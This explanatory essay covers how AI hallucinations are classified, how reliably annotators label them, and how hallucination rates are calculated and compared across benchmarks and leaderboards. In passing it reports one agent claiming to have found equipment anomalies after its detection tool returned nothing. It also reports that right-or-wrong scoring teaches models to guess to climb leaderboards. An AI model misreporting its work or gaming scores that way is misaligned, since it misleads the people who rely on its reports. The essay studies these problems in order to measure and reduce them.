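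The court's headnotes in LG München I (2026) treat an AI overview as Google's own content, not as a search result, so Google can't use the protection that European law gives to companies that merely host or index what others write. According to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich*, the court also held that Google could have compared the overview with its sources but didn't, even after the publishers first complained on 2 February. The court issued an interim injunction with fines of up to €250,000 for each violation. Google disagreed with the ruling and said in June that it would appeal (statement in Xpert.Digital's *When AI commits character assassination*, 2026).

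| Question | Walters v. OpenAI | The Munich ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Who could read it? | One journalist, who did not republish it | Anyone who made a similar search |
| Did belief matter? | Yes: a reasonable reader in his position would not have taken it as fact | The headnotes do not ask whether a particular reader believed it |
| Was the company at fault? | The judge found no negligence or actual malice | Google was directly liable, and had not checked the text after complaints |
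| What about damage? | Walters had none to recover | The publishers obtained an order to stop, not compensation |

An annotator would record much the same error in both cases, a false accusation of dishonesty against a real person or company. The legal results differ because the audience, the company's conduct, the remedy and the country's law were different. Using liability as the harm field would be a mistake, because neither Walters's defeat nor Brian Hood's decision not to sue shows that such accusations are harmless.

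An output can also cause harm without being false. Under the Munich headnotes, Google is liable for untrue factual claims and also for unlawful expressions of opinion about a company. An annotator might find no claim in such an opinion to check against a reference source, and would then have to record the harm without an error.

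## Checking that annotators can apply the categories

Separate fields for error type, origin and harm are only useful if different people fill them in the same way. Definitions that seem clear to their author may not be clear to anyone else. The standard check is to have two people label the same claims independently and compare the results.

### Setting up the test

The organizer first takes a random sample of outputs and splits them into claims. If the annotators split the outputs themselves, disagreements about categories would be hard to tell from disagreements about where a claim begins and ends. Both annotators then get the same claims, written rules and dated reference source. For each claim, they choose the label that fits best, tick any others that fit, and write "none of these" if no label does.

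The annotators' labels can be used to measure agreement (how often their best labels match), overlap (how often someone ticks a second label) and coverage (how few claims fit no category). A scheme whose only category is "error" would score perfectly on all three but be useless, so the categories also have to serve a purpose, such as helping to predict which remedy will work.

### Cohen's kappa

Two people who labelled claims without reading them would still agree some of the time, especially if there were only two labels. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

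κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of claims the annotators agree on, and pₑ is the share they would agree on by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

Suppose two annotators sort 100 false claims into factual errors and fabrications:

| | Second: factual error | Second: fabrication | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First: factual error** | 50 | 20 | 70 |
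| **First: fabrication** | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| **Total** | 60 | 40 | 100 |

They agree on 50 + 20 = 70 claims, so pₒ is 0.70. The first annotator used "factual error" for 70% of the claims and the second for 60%. If they had kept to those proportions but ignored what the claims said, both would have chosen "factual error" for 0.70 × 0.60 = 42% of claims and "fabrication" for 0.30 × 0.40 = 12%. That makes pₑ 0.54, and

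κ = (0.70 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54) = 0.16 / 0.46 ≈ 0.35

So 70% agreement is only about a third of the way from chance to 100%. The estimate is also rough, because with 100 claims, a common approximation gives a 95% confidence interval from about 0.15 to 0.54.

Kappa doesn't show why the annotators disagreed, so somebody has to read the 30 claims. If one annotator found a court ruling that the other missed, they need a better search procedure. If they disagree about whether the false claim that Brian Hood was convicted is an invented event or a wrong detail of a real scandal, they need a clearer definition.

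A high kappa doesn't show that the labels are correct, either. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026), two annotators independently judged whether 300 answers were factually correct. They agreed on 271, for a kappa of 0.81, but the paper warns that this doesn't prove the labels are free of errors. For example, two annotators who search the same incomplete database can both label a real paper as fabricated.

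### HalluTruthQA-4K

Bekhouche, Bouchekif and colleagues (2026), in *HalluTruthQA-4K*, applied a much more detailed typology to 4,000 answers in Arabic. Fanar-1-9B-Instruct, a model built mainly for Arabic, wrote the answers to questions about Islam, history, science and geography. Experts marked the exact words that were wrong. The typology has five broad types and 22 narrow ones:

| Broad type | Share of errors | Some of its narrow types |
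|---|---|---|
| Factual contradiction | 58.9% | Wrong date, number, place or person |
| Context inconsistency | 27.4% | Unsupported claim, citation mismatch |
| Factual fabrication | 11.1% | Invented entity, source, event or explanation |
| Nonsensical or irrelevant response | 1.5% | Off-topic or unintelligible answer |
| Logical inconsistency | 1.1% | Self-contradiction, invalid inference |

For example, one question was which chapter of the Quran has two places where the reader should prostrate. The model correctly answered al-Hajj but gave the verses as 18 and 29 instead of 18 and 77. The expert marked only the "29", a numeric error.

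Kappa was 0.92 for whether an answer contained a hallucination, 0.86 for the broad type and 0.80 for the narrow type. If these figures are taken at face value, people can apply even 22 categories consistently, and they agree only slightly less on the narrow types than on the broad ones.

There are good reasons to be cautious about these figures. Four experts, one per subject, labelled the answers, and two research assistants then reviewed the finished records. These records already contained the expert's decisions and explanations, although Bekhouche and colleagues call the review independent. A reviewer may accept a plausible label even if they might have chosen another when starting from a blank record. The paper's list of what the assistants checked also omits the error types, and the kappas for error type cover only records that had type labels. It is therefore unclear how Bekhouche and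 colleagues obtained the 0.86 and 0.80.

*Halluverse-M^3* (2026) used a better procedure. For each of four languages, two native speakers independently assigned hallucination types without seeing the existing labels. Kappa ranged from 0.74 for Hindi to 0.83 for English, with 0.79 for Arabic, so high agreement is evidently possible without showing annotators the labels. But their task was easier because they saw each altered text next to the original and could spot the error by comparing the two.

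Using one expert per subject also makes it hard to tell whether the subjects differ or the experts do. Factual contradictions made up 92.6% of the errors in science, context inconsistencies 60.9% of those about Islam, and fabrications 28.7% of those in geography. Some of this variation is probably real, since questions about Islam often ask for a verse or a source. But the experts didn't label one another's subjects, and a geography expert who was quicker than the others to label errors as fabrications would have produced a similar pattern.

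Some of the definitions also overlap. An "unsupported claim" is related to the question but "not supported by the verified evidence", while a "fabricated explanation" sounds specific or authoritative but is "not grounded in the verified evidence". If an answer correctly names a river but adds, without any source, that the name honours a general's daughter, both definitions fit. An annotator could therefore classify the error as either context inconsistency or fabrication. Bekhouche and colleagues attribute the lower agreement on narrow types to fine distinctions, such as that between unsupported claims and citation mismatches. But those two belong to the same broad type, so confusing them can't explain why agreement on broad types was also below 0.92. A table of the labels each reviewer chose when they disagreed would show how often they differed over whether an error was a fabrication.

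The corpus does strongly support labelling each error separately. Of the 1,789 hallucinated answers, 396 (22%) contained more than one error, and there were 2,419 errors in total. Allowing only one label per answer would have left out 630 errors (26%). The share left out would have been 41% in geography but 12% in history.

One example in the paper by Bekhouche and colleagues fits two categories. When asked which verses mention shipbuilding and which prophet practised it, the model gave the wrong verses and named Moses instead of Noah. The paper presents the answer as an example of wrong source attribution, which is a context inconsistency, but naming the wrong prophet is also an entity error, which is a factual contradiction.

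### Agreement on each type

An overall kappa can hide a category that nobody applies consistently. Badave, Borse and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Final Answers*, reported agreement separately for each type. They studied 225 records of AI agents working on simulated industrial maintenance tasks, such as looking for unusual readings from a chiller. A human reviewer and an AI judge labelled each record, which could have several types at once:

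| Type | Both used the label | Only one did | Neither did | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope (an agent acts outside its role) | 33 | 25 | 167 | 89% | 0.656 |
| Procedural (a required step is skipped or made up) | 78 | 43 | 104 | 81% | 0.613 |
| Factual (a claim contradicts the data) | 50 | 39 | 136 | 83% | 0.595 |
| Logical (a conclusion does not follow) | 4 | 23 | 198 | 90% | 0.211 |
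| Referential (a reference to something absent from the earlier steps) | 3 | 21 | 201 | 91% | 0.176 |

The referential type, the closest to fabrication, has the highest raw agreement (91%) but the lowest kappa. Both sides left the label off most records, so they would have agreed on 89% by chance. They agreed on three of the 24 records that either of them called referential. Raw agreement alone would therefore make the least reliable category appear the most reliable.

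The low kappas don't prove that the categories are unclear, because they compare people with an AI judge. Badave and colleagues attribute them to real ambiguity, on which two qualified reviewers might also disagree, but they didn't compare two people's labels for the same record. The judge may be bad at detecting such errors. Its instructions also defined the referential type more narrowly than the paper did, as references to things "that do not exist". If an agent cites a reading from a real sensor but never took that reading, the error fits the paper's definition but doesn't clearly fit the judge's. The human review also wasn't entirely blind, because the files reviewers received included the AI's verdict, which they were told to ignore at first.

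Of these records, 48.7% of those with hallucinations had more than one type. In one, the anomaly detection tool returned nothing, but an agent still reported finding anomalies in a chiller. The paper counts this as both procedural and factual, because the agent claimed to have finished a step that had failed and stated a result it had not obtained. Badave and colleagues designed their types as tags, so this overlap is not a fault.

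Agreement seems to fall as annotators have to infer more. In *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails* (2026), which tested language models on financial text, kappa was 0.883 for invented sums of money, 0.657 for judging whether a number corresponded to one in the source, and 0.451 for implicit claims, such as the claim that something "remained stable". The annotators in *Halluscoring 2026* (2026) separated hallucinations from wrong answers that openly expressed doubt, such as "I don't know", which is visible in the answer itself. Their kappas were between 0.94 and 0.98 for the 17 models tested.

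### Inventions and wrong descriptions in pictures

If this pattern holds, annotators should find it easy to tell fabrications from factual errors whenever they can easily check whether a thing exists. Mickus, Savelli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?*, provide a good test, because their reference source is a picture the annotator can see. They collected 20,000 answers to questions about images, in four languages, and had three people label nearly every one as invention, mischaracterization, misread text, miscounting or other. The existence test separated the first two labels. A thing that isn't in the image is an invention, and a thing that is there but wrongly described is a mischaracterization.

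Annotators still confused invention with mischaracterization. Some answers had an expected label, chosen by the person who wrote the error or by an AI judge. The two main ways annotators departed from it were confusing these categories and disagreeing about whether the answer contained a hallucination at all.

The guidelines may have caused some of the confusion. They list "imagined actions" under invention and "wrong activity" under mischaracterization, so an annotator could choose either category when a model describes a standing man as sitting. The existence test is hard to apply to events in text for the same reason. A rule that errors about a visible thing's actions or properties always count as mischaracterization would probably remove much of the confusion.

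Mickus and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles kappa but works for more than two annotators. They measured agreement on the type of hallucination only for answers that all the annotators agreed contained one. Alpha was 0.43 for randomly chosen model answers, 0.50 for answers preselected by an AI, and 0.63 for answers that people had written to contain one particular type of error.

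A typology therefore looks better when people test it on errors written to fit its categories. This matters for the HAD taxonomy, which separates fabricated entities from wrong facts. Xu and colleagues started with 1,240 test cases that GPT-4o had written to fit a given type, and two of the researchers checked whether each one did. They agreed on 80.56% of the cases, and 66.37% passed. The final test set contains only cases that both accepted, some of them after editing. That is a sensible way to build a test for detectors, but it removes the cases that people find hardest to classify with the taxonomy.

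The figures from Mickus and colleagues also show why it helps to split outputs into claims before annotation. When an annotator marked several errors in an answer, the researchers compared only the first. Comparing the longest instead would have cut alpha for the human-written answers from 0.63 to 0.47. In a sample record, a model's reply describes a black sheep grazing. All three annotators called this an invention, but one marked the whole reply, another two passages and the third four.

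Asking people to approve finished labels can also overstate how well they can apply the categories. In *HalluScope* (2026), which has 12 types, three annotators each checked the labels on the same 100 answers and approved 76% to 80% of them. But they agreed with one another less often. *HalluScope* attributes this mainly to disagreement about the type, because the annotators usually agreed on whether a passage was a hallucination.

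### Errors that fit no category

Gaps in a scheme usually appear only when someone applies it to new material. *Comparing clinical decision-making between colposcopists and large language models* tested ChatGPT on how to manage abnormal cells of the cervix. The researchers planned to sort its errors into seven types from an earlier study, but some parts of the answers didn't clearly fit any of them. They used that study's four broader categories instead, which solved the problem but gave less detail. One of the four is for "non-errors", such as a reasonable response that the marking scheme counts as wrong, and they put four of the 17 errors there.

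Sun, Sheng and colleagues (2024), in *AI hallucination*, built their categories from 243 instances of distorted information from ChatGPT. Three coders sorted the instances, revising a draft list over several rounds of trial coding. The final list has eight types, divided into 31 subtypes. It separates factual errors from "unfounded fabrication", as the popular list does, but has no type called misinformation. The other six types are logic errors, reasoning errors, mathematical errors, text output errors, overfitting and a catch-all class. Several of these, such as mathematical errors, have no obvious place in the popular list.

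Coders may not be able to tell factual errors from fabrication, even though the two have separate headings. Other headings look even harder to apply. "Logic errors" and "reasoning errors" sound nearly the same, and overfitting, which normally means that a model has learned its training examples too closely, is a cause that a coder can't identify from an answer alone. Trial rounds are a good way to improve a list, but new people would have to apply it to new cases to show whether it works for anyone else.

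A class called "other" ensures that every case has a class, even if none of the specific categories describes it, so a study should report how many cases ended up there. Mickus and colleagues asked annotators to use it sparingly and to explain each use in a comment. The comments can reveal a missing category. Asking annotators to use the class sparingly is riskier, because they may give awkward cases labels that don't fit.

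### No test of the popular list

No study appears to have tested whether annotators can consistently apply the popular list of factual errors, fabrication and misinformation. *HIVE* (2026), a method that detects hallucinations and predicts their type, gives one reason to expect difficulty. Its labels matched human judgment less well for the type of hallucination than for whether an answer was correct.

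A fair test of the popular list would have to tell annotators who read each output and what happened next, because otherwise they would have to guess whether it counts as misinformation, the third category. It would also have to count how often annotators give an output a second label, because agreement alone can be misleading. Two teams could each reach a kappa near 1 among their own members and still classify the accusation against Jonathan Turley differently, if one team had learned to ask first whether the output caused harm and the other whether the thing it described existed.

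## Counting hallucinations and comparing rates

The labels from the earlier steps can go into one record for each false claim. Suppose a museum guide asks a chatbot for a book about the town's old lighthouse. The chatbot recommends *The Keeper's Lamp* (2011), which does not exist, and names Mary Dunn, a real local historian, as its author. The guide prints the recommendation in a leaflet.

| Field | Entry | May it stay unknown? |
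|---|---|---|
| Claim | There is a book about the lighthouse called *The Keeper's Lamp* | No |
| Reference source and date | National library catalogue and Dunn's own list of publications, searched on 3 December 2026 | No |
| Verdict | False | No, but "unverifiable" is a possible verdict |
| Does the thing described exist? | No, so the claim is a fabrication; two more claims (author and year) depend on it | Yes, if the search is inconclusive |
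| Origin | Unknown, because the developer has not published the training data | Yes |
| Did asking again produce a right answer? | Yes, two of ten paraphrases led to a real book about the lighthouse | Yes, if nobody tried |
| Doubt expressed | None | No, because the answer shows it |
| Audience and intent | The guide, who believed it, and visitors who took about 200 leaflets; nobody meant to deceive | Yes |
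| Harm | The museum paid for a reprint; no other harm known | Yes |

If nobody asked what happened to the leaflets, the entry under harm should be "unknown", because "none" would make the chatbot look safer than anyone has shown it to be. The record should also name the model, its settings and the exact question, so that someone else can repeat the test.

Records of false claims give the number of errors, but calculating an error rate also requires a denominator. Testers therefore have to record correct answers and refusals too.

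### Four rates from one batch

Suppose a model gets 100 questions, answers 70 correctly, declines 12 and answers 18 wrongly. With c for right answers, i for wrong ones and a for refusals, there are at least three ways to calculate its hallucination rate:

- Share of all questions: i / (c + i + a) = 18/100 = 18%
- Share of attempts: i / (c + i) = 18/88 = 20.5%
- Share of questions not answered correctly: i / (i + a) = 18/30 = 60%

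If the 88 answers contain 440 claims, of which 22 are false, the rate per claim is 22/440, or 5%. There are more false claims than wrong answers because some answers contain more than one false claim. Padding lowers this rate. Adding one trivial true claim to each answer would bring it down to 22/528, or 4.2%.

All four figures are correct. The first is useful to someone about to ask a question, and the second to someone who already has an answer in front of them. An editor who has to check every statement would want the rate per claim. The 60% tells a developer what the model does when it doesn't have the right answer, but it is easily misread. Compare the original model with one that guesses at the 12 questions it used to decline, getting three right, and with one that has learned all 12 answers:

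| | Original | Guesses at the 12 | Has learned the 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right / declined / wrong | 70 / 12 / 18 | 73 / 0 / 27 | 82 / 0 / 18 |
| Wrong, of all questions | 18% | 27% | 18% |
| Wrong, of attempts | 20.5% | 27% | 18% |
| Wrong, of questions not answered correctly | 60% | 100% | 100% |

The last model is better for users than the original because it gives more right answers and no more wrong ones. But its rate by the third formula rises from 60% to 100%, the same as the guesser's, because it no longer declines any questions.

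### What current tests count

The third formula is the one behind a widely used leaderboard. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced a test of factual recall for Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. Models answer short, difficult questions without web search, under instructions to answer only if they are confident. Another model grades each answer as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. With p for the partially correct answers,

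hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

An answer of "25" where the reference answer is "24.8" is partially correct, so it adds to the denominator but not the numerator. The test also produces a net score, 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a), which ranges from −100 to 100.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* has 3,000 questions, down from 6,000 in the previous version. Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, so most models score lower and the two versions are not comparable. Claude Fable 5.2 at its maximum setting leads on both accuracy (79%) and net score (67). The difference between those figures implies that it answered about 12% of the questions wrongly. That is about 57% of the 21% it did not answer correctly, which makes its hallucination rate about 57%, give or take a few points for rounding. Claude 4.1 Opus, the leader in 2025, had 36% accuracy and a net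 score of 4.8, which implies wrong answers to 31% of questions and a hallucination rate of about 49%. Even allowing for the different questions, the newer model's higher rate does not show that it misleads people more often, because it answered a smaller share of all questions wrongly.

Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. LFM3-1.7B, whose name suggests it has only 1.7 billion parameters, is third, at 8%. A model that small is unlikely to answer many of the questions correctly, so it probably has a low rate because it declines most of them.

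In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) instead count hallucinations in conversations about law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming, with two follow-up questions in each. Models have to cite sources except in programming, and a claim counts as a hallucination if the cited source doesn't exist or has the wrong details (a reference failure), or if the source doesn't support the claim (a content failure). In one content failure, a model correctly cited the paper that introduced the SimpleQA test but wrote that the test covers "time-sensitive knowledge". According to the paper, the test's questions should have answers that do not change.

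The rate is the share of hallucinated claims among those the judging program could extract and check, with up to five claims sampled from each response. This limit keeps a long answer from counting more than a short one. The program extracts only claims that come with a reference, so it doesn't count a false statement without one. It does count a true statement with the wrong source as a hallucination.

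For programming questions, the unit is the whole response, which fails if it contains even one invented package, function or argument. The headline figure is the simple average of the rates for the four subjects, three measured per claim and one per response. Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 60.0% without web search and 30.2% with it, the lowest of any configuration tested. Newer models have since replaced all of those in the study.

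Separating the two kinds of failure changes the comparison between models. These are the results for questions about research papers:

| Model | Reference failures | Content failures | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 28.1% | 73.8% | 75.3% |
| The same, with web search | 6.4% | 51.6% | 52.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% | 84.0% |
| The same, with web search | 7.0% | 29.5% | 29.6% |

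With web search, GPT-5.2 and Opus gave bad references at about the same low rate, but GPT-5.2 misreported what its sources said in about half its claims and did much worse than Opus. A study that looked only for bad references would miss this gap and conclude that searching had nearly solved the problem. Fan and colleagues suggest that the models' choice of sources explains the gap, since Claude cited encyclopedias more often and GPT cited papers, many of which were PDFs that the models couldn't open.

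The judging program also makes mistakes. In a check of about 120 claims from ten responses, it agreed with two human annotators on 97.0% of references but only 87.9% of content. The annotators agreed with each other on only 92.5% of content. If all the program's disagreements with the annotators went in the same direction, a measured rate of 30% could mean a true rate anywhere from 18% to 42%. That is the worst case, but small differences between models on this test are still unreliable.

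Vectara, a company that sells retrieval systems, tests faithfulness instead of knowledge. Its leaderboard gives each model a set of unpublished articles to summarize. A detection model then scores each summary from 0 to 1, and anything below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. A summary with one wrong word therefore counts the same as one with five invented paragraphs if both score below 0.5. The rate also depends on the detection model and the threshold Vectara chose. Because the leaderboard checks summaries only against the articles, a model could do well on it and badly on AA-Omniscience.

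Harvey LAB-AA, a test of legal work, reports the average number of hallucinations per task, separately for material and minor ones. Artificial Analysis has one model list the suspected falsehoods in each document and a second model try to dismiss them. The check covers each document's claims about the case files but not its citations to case law, so an invented ruling like Varghese would not count as a hallucination.

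### One model on several tests

GPT-5, released by OpenAI in 2025, is old now, but its results show how far apart the rates for one model family can be:

| Test | Rate | Share of what |
|---|---|---|
| LongFact, without web search | About 1% | Claims in long answers on well-documented subjects |
| AA-Omniscience (2025), high reasoning | 81% | Questions not answered correctly |
| The same answers, recalculated | 49% | All questions |
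| HalluHard, with reasoning, without web search | 65% | Average of four subjects |

The rate falls from 81% to 49% only because the second definition divides the same wrong answers by a larger number of questions. GPT-5 answered 39% of the questions correctly, and 81% of the remaining 61% is 49% of the total.

LongFact and HalluHard both mostly count claims, so the difference between them has other causes. LongFact's questions are about subjects that the web covers extensively. For HalluHard, Fan and colleagues deliberately chose obscure material, such as papers with 5 to 30 citations, and required a source for each claim. In a separate experiment with short questions, they found that models declined more often when asked about invented artworks and papers than about real but little-known ones. A test made up mostly of invented items would therefore make the same models look more careful.

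A model's hallucination rate also depends on its settings. On HalluHard's legal questions, GPT-5.2's rate was 46.4% without reasoning, 28.8% at low effort, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high. Any of these figures could accurately be reported as GPT-5.2's rate if the reasoning setting were left out.

Even a developer's figure for its own model can change within hours. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) reports that OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2%, but by 5:20 that afternoon it gave 2%. The rate for the older GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers would be its best estimate of the performance available to users. The corrected figures may well be better, but they also changed Astra's rate from about a third of Sol's to about a fifth, and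 a reader who had saved the first version could not have known why.

### Why right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing

Most tests of AI models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a refusal. Kalai and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that this teaches models to guess, much as it teaches students never to leave an exam question blank. If a model has a probability p of being right, a guess earns p points on average and "I don't know" earns zero, so guessing is the better strategy whenever p is above zero. Developers who use such scores to choose between versions of a model will tend to keep the one that guesses when it is unsure.

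In the constructed batch, the model that guessed at 12 questions instead of declining them raised its accuracy from 70% to 73%, which would move it up a leaderboard, but it also gave 50% more wrong answers.

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t, and scoring it accordingly. A right answer earns 1 point, a refusal 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. The expected score for answering is then

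E = p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Putting both terms over 1 − t gives

E = [p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t] / (1 − t) = (p − t) / (1 − t)

This is positive only when p is greater than t. At p = t, the model neither gains nor loses by answering, so t is the break-even confidence. A threshold of 50% means a penalty of 1 point, 75% means 3 points and 90% means 9. A threshold of zero means no penalty, which is ordinary right-or-wrong scoring.

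| Score for the batch of 100 | Original | Guesses at the 12 | Has learned the 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 70 | 73 | 82 |
| Penalty of 1 (t = 50%) | 52 | 46 | 64 |
| Penalty of 3 (t = 75%) | 16 | −8 | 28 |

Either penalty puts the guesser last and still gives the model that learned the answers the credit it deserves.

### Penalties in practice

The net score in AA-Omniscience applies this idea on a large scale, with a penalty of 1. It separates models that right-or-wrong scoring can't. In 2025, Grok 4 and GPT-5 both had an accuracy of 39%, but their hallucination rates of 64% and 81% imply net scores of about 0 and −10.

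The same results also show a weakness in the net score. Only three of the 36 models scored above zero, so a program that declined every question would have come fourth. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this but reply that no real model behaved that way, since even the most cautious attempted 42% of the questions. The best model now scores 67, so declining every question would no longer put a program near the top. Publishing accuracy beside the net score addresses most of the remaining objection.

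Choosing the penalty is harder, because it depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. A wrong answer in a pub quiz is about as bad as a blank, while a wrong dose could be far worse than a refusal. No single leaderboard can represent both. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the confidence threshold in the instructions, so that a test can use several thresholds and check whether the model adjusts. As Jackson and colleagues describe it, the AA-Omniscience prompt states that declining is better than being wrong but gives no figure, so a model that answered only when it was 90% sure would follow the instructions but still lose points.

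A threshold also helps only if the model can accurately estimate its chance of being right. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 3, and a model estimates that it is 90% likely to be right. Its expected gain is 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 points per answer. If it is actually right 60% of the time, it loses an average of 0.6 points instead. Better scoring can give developers a reason to correct such overconfidence, but it doesn't give the model a way to identify its wrong answers. Fan and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 declined considerably more often with reasoning than without it, especially on little-known subjects, while DeepSeek's models showed the opposite trend. How often a model declines evidently depends on how developers build it as well as on how others score it.

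It is unclear whether penalties have made models more honest. The best net score has risen from 4.8 to 67 since November 2025, on a harder set of questions, but the highest accuracy also rose, from 39% to 79%. Models that know more would score higher under any of these rules. A proper test would be to train otherwise identical models with and without the penalty, then compare them on questions neither had seen.

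Kalai and colleagues also want the main tests to change, since a separate hallucination test does little if the leaderboards developers care about most still reward guessing. Artificial Analysis has moved in this direction by including AA-Omniscience in its general Intelligence Index, where accuracy counts for 10% and one minus the hallucination rate for 5%. On the constructed batch, the original model would get 7 + 2 = 9 points out of 15 from these two parts. The guesser would drop to 7.3, as intended. But the model that learned all 12 answers would also drop, to 8.2 + 0 = 8.2, because its hallucination rate by this formula is 100%. Using the net score in the Index would avoid penalizing a model for replacing refusals with correct answers.

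### What a report has to state

Anyone publishing a rate should give the counts of right, partly right, wrong and declined answers, so that readers can calculate all three per-question rates. A per-claim rate also needs the total number of claims and an explanation of how the evaluators split answers into claims and chose which ones to check.

Hallucination counts mean little unless the report explains what made an answer wrong, which reference source was used and on what date, and how claims were handled when the source neither confirmed nor refuted them. If a program graded the answers, the report should name it and give how often its judgments matched those of human graders. The report should also describe how the questions were chosen and give the model's exact version, its reasoning setting, whether it could search the web, and whether its instructions allowed it to decline to answer.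 When any of this changes, the report should show the old and new figures together and give the reason for the change.

Rates from small samples also need a margin of error. For 18 wrong answers in 100, a 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 12% to 27%. Claims from the same answer are not independent, since a model that invents a book will usually invent its author and year too. The margin for the 440 claims should therefore take into account that they came from only 88 answers, or it will be too narrow.
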